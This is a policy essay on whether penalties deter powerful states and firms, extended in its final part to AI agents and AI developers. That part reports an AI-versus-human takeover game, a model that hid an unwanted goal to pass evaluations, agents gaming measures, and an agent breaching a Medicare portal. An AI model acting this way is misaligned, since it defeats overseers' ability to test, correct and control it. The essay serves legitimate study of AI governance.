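Most sanctions scholars correctly predicted in 2022 that sanctions would damage Russia's economy without making it withdraw. Most supported them anyway, because they thought a country that never carried out its threats would not deter the next invader. The argument is sensible, but nobody can count how many invasions sanctions have deterred.

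Sanctions on Iran, whose economy is much smaller than Russia's, cut its trade with the countries imposing them by about 55%, according to Felbermayr, Kirilakha and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Sanctions Data Base*. That is more than twice the fall for Russia. This difference fits the idea that strong targets suffer less, but it comes from only two countries, under different sanctions.

### Antigua against the United States

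The World Trade Organization (WTO) allows a closer comparison, because weak and strong countries use the same procedure. A member that thinks another has broken trade rules can bring a case. If it wins and the loser does not comply, the WTO does not collect a penalty itself, but the winner can ask for permission to retaliate, normally by raising tariffs, up to the value of the trade it is losing.

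In 2003 Antigua and Barbuda, a Caribbean country with fewer than 100,000 people, complained that American laws shut out its online casinos. It won the main points in 2004 and again on appeal in 2005, and in 2007 another panel found the United States had still not complied. Antigua asked for the right to retaliate by $3.44 billion a year, while the United States proposed $500,000. The arbitrators settled on $21 million because they assumed the United States could have complied just by opening up betting on horse races.

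The American economy produced about $14.5 trillion in 2007, or $21 million every 46 seconds. The same sum was more than 1% of Antigua's annual output. Tariffs would have hurt Antigua more than the United States, since the islands depend on American imports, so the arbitrators let Antigua stop protecting American copyrights and other intellectual property instead. The WTO gave formal permission in 2013. Antigua discussed selling American films and music without paying for them, but American officials warned that this would damage Antigua's own interests, and it did not go ahead. By 2018 Antigua put its accumulated losses at more than $300 million. The United States kept its restrictions and began withdrawing its promise to open its gambling market, offering compensation to larger trading partners.

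The outcome was different when the winner could hurt American exporters:

| Winner and dispute | Retaliation per year | What the United States did |
|---|---|---|
| Antigua, online gambling | $21 million authorised | Kept its restrictions |
| EU, tax breaks for exporters | About $4 billion authorised | Repealed most of them in 2004 and the rest in 2006 |
| EU and others, steel tariffs | About $2.2 billion threatened by the EU | Lifted the tariffs in December 2003 |
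| Brazil, cotton subsidies | About $830 million planned for 2010 | Paid Brazil to hold off |

In the tax case, the EU began with an extra tariff of 5% in March 2004 and added a percentage point each month until Congress acted in October. In the steel case, it drew up a list of American products to target, including Florida oranges, a year before a presidential election. In the cotton case, the United States in effect paid to continue the violation: Brazil accepted $147 million a year from 2010 and a final $300 million in 2014, while American cotton farmers kept much of their support.

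The offender and the rules were the same, so the winner's strength seems to have made a large difference. The disputes differed in other ways, though, since online gambling raised moral objections in the United States and President Bush said the steel tariffs had already served their purpose. Small countries that win a case do sometimes get the policy changed. In 1997 the United States let its limits on underwear from Costa Rica expire weeks after losing a case about them, though it faced no prospect of retaliation.

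Even a powerful country that wins a WTO case gets little compensation for past losses, because retaliation normally covers only trade lost after the deadline for compliance. The United States therefore kept whatever it had gained from about 20 months of steel tariffs. A country that expects to lose can profit from the delay, much as a company can. The United States has also weakened the procedure by blocking appointments to the WTO's appeals body, which stopped hearing cases in December 2019. A losing country can now avoid a final ruling by appealing to a body with no judges.

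### Rulings that powerful states defied or obeyed

The ICJ has no equivalent of authorised tariffs. If a state ignores its judgment, the winner can turn to the UN Security Council, where the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France each have a veto.

In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had broken international law by mining Nicaraguan harbours and by arming and training the Contras, a rebel army, and that it owed Nicaragua compensation. The United States, which had already withdrawn from the case, vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply, and in October Congress gave the Contras another $100 million. Nicaragua dropped its claim in 1991, after an election had brought in a government friendlier to Washington, and received no damages.

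China rejected a ruling over the South China Sea in much the same way. In 2016 an arbitration tribunal found that China had no legal basis for claiming historic rights to resources across most of that sea, and that its base on Mischief Reef lay in waters where the Philippines had exclusive economic rights. China had refused to take part, declared the award void and kept the base. Later that year it let Filipino fishermen back to another reef, Scarborough Shoal, as the tribunal said it should, but only after a new Philippine president, Rodrigo Duterte, had set the award aside and visited Beijing. The Chinese coast guard later resumed driving boats away.

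Powerful states obey more often when the matter is less important to them. In 2014 the ICJ ordered Japan to stop its Antarctic whaling programme. Japan cancelled the next season's hunt, then resumed whaling there a year later under a redesigned programme. In 2019 it left the whaling convention and moved its commercial hunt to its own waters. The same year, Russia paid the Netherlands €2.7 million, half of what a tribunal had awarded, for seizing a Greenpeace ship in the Arctic. Russia had earlier ignored both an order to release the ship promptly and the arbitration that followed.

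China lost a WTO case in 2014 over its export quotas on rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics, and removed the quotas soon after. The United States, the EU and Japan had brought the case and could have retaliated heavily if China had kept the quotas. In 2025 China restricted these exports again by requiring licences, citing national security.

The cases that reach a court are also not representative of what powerful states do. The ICJ can hear a dispute only if both sides have accepted its authority in some form, and of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, only Britain still accepts its general jurisdiction. The United States withdrew its acceptance during the Nicaragua case. States can withdraw like this without relocating, which a company may have to do to escape a strict regulator.

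### Fines on Poland and Hungary

Unlike most enforcers of international law, the European Union sends large sums to its poorer members, so when one refuses to pay a fine, the European Commission can deduct it from the next transfer. Payment is therefore almost certain. If the fine still doesn't make the government comply, it is probably smaller than what the government gains by disobeying.

In September 2021 the EU's Court of Justice fined Poland €500,000 a day for continuing to dig coal at Turów, near the Czech border, after the court had ordered it to stop. Poland kept digging and refused to pay. The Commission deducted about €68 million from Poland's EU funds to cover the fines that built up before Poland settled with the Czech Republic in February 2022, and the mine stayed open. The fine cost Poland less than closing the mine would have, because the mine fed a power station that supplied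 several percent of the country's electricity.

A second fine, of €1 million a day from October 2021, concerned a chamber that could discipline judges for their rulings. Poland abolished the chamber in July 2022 but replaced it with another that the Commission thought inadequate. The court halved the daily fine in April 2023, and the fine ended that June after reaching a total of roughly €550 million. In February 2025 an EU court rejected Poland's attempt to recover €320 million of the deductions.

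The Commission was also withholding far more than this. In February 2024 it cleared the way for Poland to receive up to €137 billion, after voters had replaced the government and the new one had promised to restore the courts' independence, though much of the promised legislation had not passed. The money may have influenced voters, but they had many other reasons to want a change, and the penalty had not made the previous government comply.

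In June 2024 the court ordered Hungary to pay €200 million for denying people a fair chance to claim asylum, plus €1 million for each day it failed to comply. Hungary did not pay, so the Commission began deducting the money. At the end of 2025 the asylum rules were still in place, and the total had reached about €766 million. The daily fine comes to around €38 a year for each Hungarian. Prime Minister Viktor Orbán had built much of his support on keeping migrants out. A fine is a weak threat to a government whose voters like the policy, because all taxpayers share the cost.

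Larger sums got more of a response. The EU had frozen more than €20 billion in funding for Hungary over corruption, the courts and civil rights. Hungary changed its laws on the judiciary in 2023, and that December the Commission gave it access to €10.2 billion. Critics doubted that the changes were enough. The decision came a day before a summit at which the EU needed Hungary not to veto membership talks with Ukraine.

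### The International Criminal Court

The International Criminal Court (ICC), which opened in The Hague in 2002, tries individuals, including heads of government, for genocide, war crimes and similar offences. It does not fine countries. The United States, Russia, China and India have not joined, but the court can try their citizens for crimes committed in member countries. The court has no police and relies on its members to make arrests.

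*Can the International Criminal Court Deter Atrocity?* (Hyeran Jo and Beth Simmons, 2016) compares how many civilians governments and rebel groups deliberately killed in civil wars before and after the court gained authority over them. Governments that had joined the court killed fewer, and killings also tended to fall when the court showed it was willing to prosecute. Among rebels, the effect appeared mainly in groups that wanted recognition at home or abroad. Jo and Simmons think that fear of prison and fear of losing that recognition both deter killings.

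Governments choose whether to join the International Criminal Court, and those planning a massacre have good reason not to, so members might commit fewer atrocities even if the court deterred no one. Jo and Simmons tried to correct for this, but no statistical method removes the problem entirely. Downs and colleagues raised the same problem about treaties in general. Jo and Simmons's evidence also comes from civil wars, mostly in weaker states, so it is little help in judging whether the court can deter a country with a veto on the Security Council.

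Powerful states can punish the International Criminal Court. In November 2024 the court issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, over the war in Gaza. In February 2025 President Trump authorised sanctions on its staff, as he had in 2020 over an investigation that included American conduct in Afghanistan. By the end of 2025 the United States had sanctioned 11 of the court's judges and prosecutors. The sanctions freeze any American assets they have and forbid Americans to do business with them. Many foreign banks and companies also cut ties with them to avoid trouble. The Atlantic Council's *Global Sanctions Dashboard* considered in February 2025 whether the EU could protect the court with its "blocking statute", a law that forbids European companies to obey certain foreign sanctions.

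This resembles the pressure on officials in Glaeser and Shleifer's model of subversion. The judges did not give in during 2025, and that July they refused Israel's request to withdraw the warrant. Sanctions may still discourage people from taking such jobs or opening new investigations.

The court's members do not always make arrests either. In September 2024 Mongolia, which belongs to the court and depends on Russia for fuel, welcomed Vladimir Putin despite the court's warrant for his arrest. The warrant did restrict his travel, since a year earlier he had stayed away from a summit in South Africa, another member. Duterte took the Philippines out of the court while he was president, but he became more vulnerable after he left office and fell out with his successor. In March 2025 Philippine police arrested him over killings in his war on drugs and put him on a plane to The Hague.

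## What the record says about AI agents and AI companies

States act through people who can be arrested, as Duterte was before he was flown to The Hague. An AI agent, meaning software that carries out long tasks with little supervision, can act without a person deciding each step. Legal scholars disagree about whether penalties could restrain such agents as they restrain firms and states. Agents have no enforcement history, so the answer depends on theory and on how closely agents resemble firms and states. The evidence on large firms applies more directly to the companies that build agents, since they are large firms themselves.

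### An agent with nothing to lose

AI systems are property under present law. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that penalties therefore cannot deter a capable agent whose goals differ from those its makers intended. The company that owns the agent may shut it down or retrain it at any time, and has a commercial reason to, since a system that serves its owner's goals more closely is worth more. An agent that already expects to be shut down or retrained loses nothing more by breaking the law. It also has no assets, so it is in effect judgment-proof.

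Salib and Goldstein model the resulting conflict as a game in which humans are one player and AIs are the other. Humans "attack" by shutting down, retraining or completely controlling the AI. The AI attacks by doing anything that permanently stops humans from interfering with it.

| | AI attacks | AI leaves humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| **Humans leave AI alone** | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

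Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does. Both therefore attack and end up with 1,000 instead of the 3,000 they would get if neither attacked. Signing a peace agreement would not prevent this, because the winner of an all-out conflict would leave no court to enforce it.

The proposed remedy is to let AIs make contracts, own property and sue for harm, as corporations can. An AI might then design a vaccine in exchange for computing time. Each deal is small enough for a court to enforce. In the model, a deal is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 deals each side has earned more than the 5,000 it could have seized by attacking.

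This calculation values a deal in the distant future as highly as one today. If future deals are discounted, adding more of them can make up the difference only when the discount is tiny, although Salib and Goldstein write that discounting would generally just mean more deals were needed. If each deal is worth a fraction d less than the one before, an endless series is worth 3/d, which exceeds 5,000 only when d is below 0.06%. That limit equals a discount of about 20% a year with one deal a day, but only 0.7% a year with one a month. The discount also has to cover the chance that the relationship ends, for instance because the company replaces the model. The payoffs are invented, so these thresholds only illustrate the problem. Discounting also limits reciprocity between states.

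Even when trade is worth more than attacking, each side must expect the other to choose it. Suppose peaceful trade is worth 6,000 to each side in the long run. An AI that trades while humans attack gets nothing, so it does better to trade only if it thinks the chance that humans will trade is above one half. If trade is worth 10,000, the threshold falls to one in six. Salib and Goldstein think legal rights would help by signalling what humans intend to do.

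Their argument applies only to AIs of moderate power. People can control a weak system whether or not it has rights, and an overwhelmingly strong one has no need to trade. Between these extremes, both sides can gain by avoiding war because war destroys resources. If a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side had an even chance of winning, each could expect 40% from fighting and should prefer any peaceful split that gave it more. But the split could be very unequal. If the AI had a 95% chance of winning, it could expect 76% from war and humans 4%. Both could still gain from a deal, but the AI would have no reason to accept one that gave humans more than 24%.

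Salib and Goldstein address the related worry that a superior AI would have no use for people. They argue that an AI with limited computing time gains by leaving its less valuable tasks to humans, even if it could do them better itself. They concede that the argument fails if the AI runs short of something people need to survive, such as energy.

Once an AI agent owns property, a court can fine it, bar it from a market and fit the penalty to the offence. Salib and Goldstein would forbid agents to buy weapons or political influence, or to improve their own abilities without human oversight. They would base the penalty on how much a violation helped the agent become uncontrollable, since the violation might not yet have harmed anyone.

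The corporate record supports part of this. Corporations have long held these rights, and they mostly trade with people and governments instead of fighting them, but they also break rules when doing so is profitable. A court can seize an owner's property, but the owner can also use it to pay lawyers and lobbyists, and in Glaeser and Shleifer's model an offender can become harder to deter as it grows. Salib and Goldstein accept that rights could help a moderately powerful AI become an overwhelming one. Of all its duties, a rich agent would have most reason to escape those meant to prevent this.

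### Finding the right agent to punish

A penalty also has to reach the offender. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a household in 2030 that lets an AI agent speed up its internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself and consults several other companies' systems. Three months later the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection. Some of the agents involved no longer exist, and nobody can say which one approved the change. Firms can also merge and dissolve, but they need lawyers and paperwork to do so.

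Arbel and his co-authors propose an "algorithmic corporation", owned by identifiable people and run by AIs. It would hold the money and computing power that the agents need, and a digital certificate would mark every act done in its name. The agents in charge would have reason to share control only with agents that had the same goals, since a careless or hostile one could waste the corporation's resources or make it liable for damages. Arbel and his co-authors expect badly run algorithmic corporations to go broke over time, leaving those that respond to liability much as an ordinary firm does.

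When the *Bestfoods* ruling shielded parent companies from their subsidiaries' cleanup costs, toxic emissions at the subsidiaries' plants rose. AI agents could similarly place a risky task in an algorithmic corporation with few assets, and starting a new one might cost almost nothing. The human owners might be liable for harm they could reasonably have prevented, but it is hard to show that they could have prevented it when the agents acted without asking them. A minimum-asset rule of the kind Shavell analysed would probably be necessary.

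### Where the comparison with firms and states breaks down

Firms and states are superhuman mainly because they combine the work of many people, who also restrain them. An AI agent lacks some of these restraints but could be easier to inspect.

| | Firms and states | AI agents | Effect on deterrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal punishment | Managers and officials can go to prison | Only a user or developer can, and may not know what the agent did | Weaker |
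| Dissent | Some staff leak documents or refuse orders | Copies of one model probably behave alike | Weaker, unless the makers train the model to refuse |
| Moral views | Differ from person to person | Depend on training | Could go either way |
| Rivals | Usually face others of similar strength | Face other companies' agents, unless one system pulls far ahead | Weaker if one system dominates |
| Visibility | Make many decisions in private conversation | Run on computers that can log each step, and inspectors can test copies | Stronger, if the enforcer has access |

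Replacing managers with AI agents removes the threat of prison, but this may matter less than it seems, because prosecutors seldom put managers in prison. Even a small chance of ruin, however, can restrain a manager who has a valuable career to lose, which an AI agent does not.

The loss of civil liability could be more serious in government. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, in *Law-Following AI* (2025), imagine a prison warden who forges a doctor's note to deny an inmate medicine, permanently damaging the inmate's eyesight. The inmate can sue a human warden, and the state will probably pay. If an AI agent runs the prison and does the same thing, the inmate cannot sue it, because American civil rights law does not count it as a person. The staff who withheld the medicine are not liable because the agent deceived them, and the state may be immune. Schwartz's research on police shows that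 officials rarely pay damages themselves, but in this example the victim may get nothing from the state either.

O'Keefe and his co-authors worry most about losing human dissent. A would-be dictator needs soldiers, police and officials, some of whom may refuse orders. Such dissent is unreliable. The DuPont employee, for example, kept quiet because he needed his pay. An AI agent doesn't need pay, and its makers could train every copy either to refuse illegal orders or to obey them, though some customers would prefer obedience.

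Much enforcement depends on rivals. The European Union could make the United States repeal a tax break, but Antigua could not get it to open its gambling market. Salib and Goldstein think the first AI with human-level abilities might have no rival of similar power, since its copies could share goals and act as one. Copies might also trust each other more than people do. In laboratory experiments, leniency broke up cartels mainly by destroying trust, so it might work much less well against a cartel of identical agents. Nobody seems to have tested that with real penalties.

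In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) raises a more basic doubt, that an agent's motives may be so unlike a person's or a firm's that the threat of a penalty has no effect. Arbel and colleagues answer that almost any goal requires money and computing power, so an agent will try to avoid losing them. This is convincing for an agent whose plans stretch over years, but less so for one that finishes its task in an hour, because a fine imposed next year cannot take anything that agent still needs. PG&E's turnover of chief executives caused a similar problem over a period of years.

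### Designing agents to obey the law

If penalties are an unreliable check on AI agents, their makers could try to build agents that obey the law. O'Keefe and colleagues contrast law-following agents, which refuse illegal orders, with "AI henchmen", which break the law for their users whenever the expected gain exceeds the expected cost, like the calculating offender in Becker's model. They doubt that penalizing users would restrain henchmen, because illegal acts by agents may be hard to detect and to link to the harm, companies can shield their assets, and governments have immunity.

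They point out that the law already supplements penalties for firms and states with other safeguards. It grants corporate charters only for lawful purposes, requires directors to watch for violations, and generally keeps convicted felons out of the FBI and the armed forces. For high-stakes government work, they would therefore require proof that an agent follows the law before anyone deploys it. They are less sure about requiring this of private companies, where licensing could slow innovation and restrict personal freedom.

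Kolt also sees advantages in an agent that treats the law as a standard for its own conduct and not just as a list of penalties. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called this the "internal point of view". In the vignette studies of managers, the threat of punishment made almost no difference to people who already thought the offence seriously wrong, which suggests that an agent with a similar disposition might obey even when nobody was watching. Kolt cautions that researchers do not yet know how to produce such an agent reliably.

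In some ways, an AI agent should be easier to constrain than a firm. A regulator could put an agent through a thousand simulated temptations before approving it, which it cannot do with a chief executive. Salib and Goldstein suggest requiring agents to log how they use computing power and to hand over copies of themselves. O'Keefe and colleagues add that a state with reliably law-following agents would need less policing and could intrude less on people's privacy.

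All this depends on reliable tests. Kolt notes that AI agents often find shortcuts that satisfy a measure without achieving its purpose. Salib and Goldstein describe an experiment in which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, trained a model to have an unwanted goal. The model decided to hide the goal until it had passed its evaluations. It also matters who runs the tests. In Gujarat, auditors paid by the factories they inspected filed false reports.

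Agents may also help to write and enforce the rules that bind them. Kolt expects them to be subject to the law, to use it when they sign contracts or go to court, and to help make it. A Brazilian city used AI to draft legislation in 2023, and Anthropic credits several Claude models with helping to write the document that guides Claude's behaviour. An agent that drafts a rule could weaken it directly, without having to persuade a regulator as a company does. Kolt gives the example of an agent that writes lenient cryptocurrency regulations to make its own transactions easier. The same few models might also draft laws and help judges interpret them, so one flaw could affect both.

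AI could strengthen enforcement too. If agents caught nearly every violation, small fines would deter as effectively as large ones do now, and firms would have less reason to contest them. Kolt warns that near-perfect enforcement would also catch trivial offences and make civil disobedience almost impossible.

Someone still has to make developers build agents that follow the law. Kolt suspects that developers will resist building in any sanction that would lose them business, so deterring AI companies matters even to people who care mainly about the agents.

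### Fines compared with revenue

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, about $185 million a day, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). The main laws written for developers of the most advanced models set these maximum fines:

| Law | Maximum fine | Time Anthropic needed to take in that much |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (fines possible since August 2026) | 3% of the previous year's worldwide revenue, or €15 million if that is more | About 22 hours |
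| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (in force since January 2026) | $1 million per violation | About 8 minutes |
| New York's RAISE Act (takes effect in January 2027) | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | About 8 minutes, then 23 minutes |

The European figure is low because the fine is based on the previous year's revenue and Anthropic has grown fast. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $1.4 billion. If that quarter was typical of the year, the largest fine the EU could impose in 2026 would be about $168 million. A fine in 2027 would be based on 2026 revenue and could exceed $1 billion. That would hurt a company that had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter. For a fast-growing company, a later decision allows a larger fine, which reverses the usual effect of delay.

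A fine should be compared with what a company gains by breaking the rule, rather than with its revenue. California's law mainly requires large developers to publish their safety plans, follow them and report serious incidents. Complying costs little, so breaking the law usually saves little. A company would gain more by skipping a safety test that would delay a new model. Suppose a week's delay cost Anthropic 5% of that week's revenue, or about $65 million. A $1 million fine would be far too small to make the company wait, even if it were certain to be imposed. Prosecutors would have to prove about 65 separate violations for the fines to match the gain.

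The EU can also tell a company to restrict or withdraw a model, which is a stronger tool than a fine. Like the cap on Wells Fargo's growth, this can cost a company more the longer it refuses to comply. The EU's record against American technology companies gives some reason to doubt it would act quickly. Ireland has struggled to collect its privacy fines on technology companies, and Trump has threatened tariffs over European penalties on American firms.

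### Harms larger than a developer can pay for

Ordinary liability has no fixed limit, but a developer can pay only what it has. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) judged that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily pay $20 billion in damages, roughly the most that commercial insurers would cover for one company. Smaller developers probably could not, and Trout was unsure about OpenAI and Anthropic.

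His figures date from mid-2025, when he put Anthropic's yearly revenue at about $2 billion. The company now earns more than that in two weeks, so it could probably raise the money. But it has also committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, and in a bankruptcy its suppliers could compete with victims for whatever was left.

Even the largest AI developers could not pay in full for a $1 trillion disaster, since by Trout's figures they had net assets of hundreds of billions of dollars. Insurance could not cover the rest, because the whole American property and casualty industry has a surplus of only about $1.1 trillion for every kind of loss. Existing policies also generally exclude war-like acts, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure.

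Trout thinks a shortage of assets to cover damages of up to $20 billion is not the main reason AI developers take too little care. He doubts that the heads of OpenAI and xAI would behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. He gives more weight to the race for customers, founders' overconfidence, and the fact that rivals can use safety research one company pays for. As evidence, he cites reports that developers rushed tests for dangerous abilities or ran them only after releasing a model. If he is right, a larger fine would help only when it outweighed the value of winning the race.

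Trout recommends making the few leading developers insure against catastrophes, preferably through a single specialised insurer that they own jointly. The insurer would set safety conditions for all of them, so no company would fall behind by complying. Because the owners would share the cost of each other's disasters, they would have a reason to watch each other closely. Trout would not let a developer insure itself through its own subsidiary.

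Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, and nobody has tried his proposal on AI developers. Police insurance is a rough comparison. Insurers put pressure on towns, but not on large cities, which insure themselves. A compulsory scheme would stop AI developers from doing the same. The insurer would still have to be willing to refuse cover to a company whose products governments and businesses rely on, and regulators have often been unwilling to act against giant banks.

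### A breach that Australia learned about months later

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Nobody told the government until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

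OpenAI may have needed time to find out what its agent had done, so the delay does not prove that it hid the breach. But the delay does show how much an enforcer can depend on the developer for information. The records that could make agents easier to monitor than people are mostly on the developer's computers. DuPont also held information that enforcers needed when it tested its neighbours' tap water and kept the results to itself.

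A larger fine would not necessarily have made OpenAI disclose the breach sooner. As in Werle's model, a company that expects to escape discovery has little financial reason to report itself. Fear for its reputation may not have added much pressure, because customers rarely leave a company over harm to outsiders. OpenAI disclosed the breach anyway, and may have had other reasons to do so, such as a legal duty or the fear of a leak. It is impossible to tell from one disclosed case how many others stay secret.

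New reporting duties only partly address this problem. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and New York will give them 72 hours. But California's definition mostly covers deaths, injuries and signs of catastrophic risk, so a breach with minor effects in another country would probably not count. The state also can't penalize late reporting unless it finds out that there was something to report.
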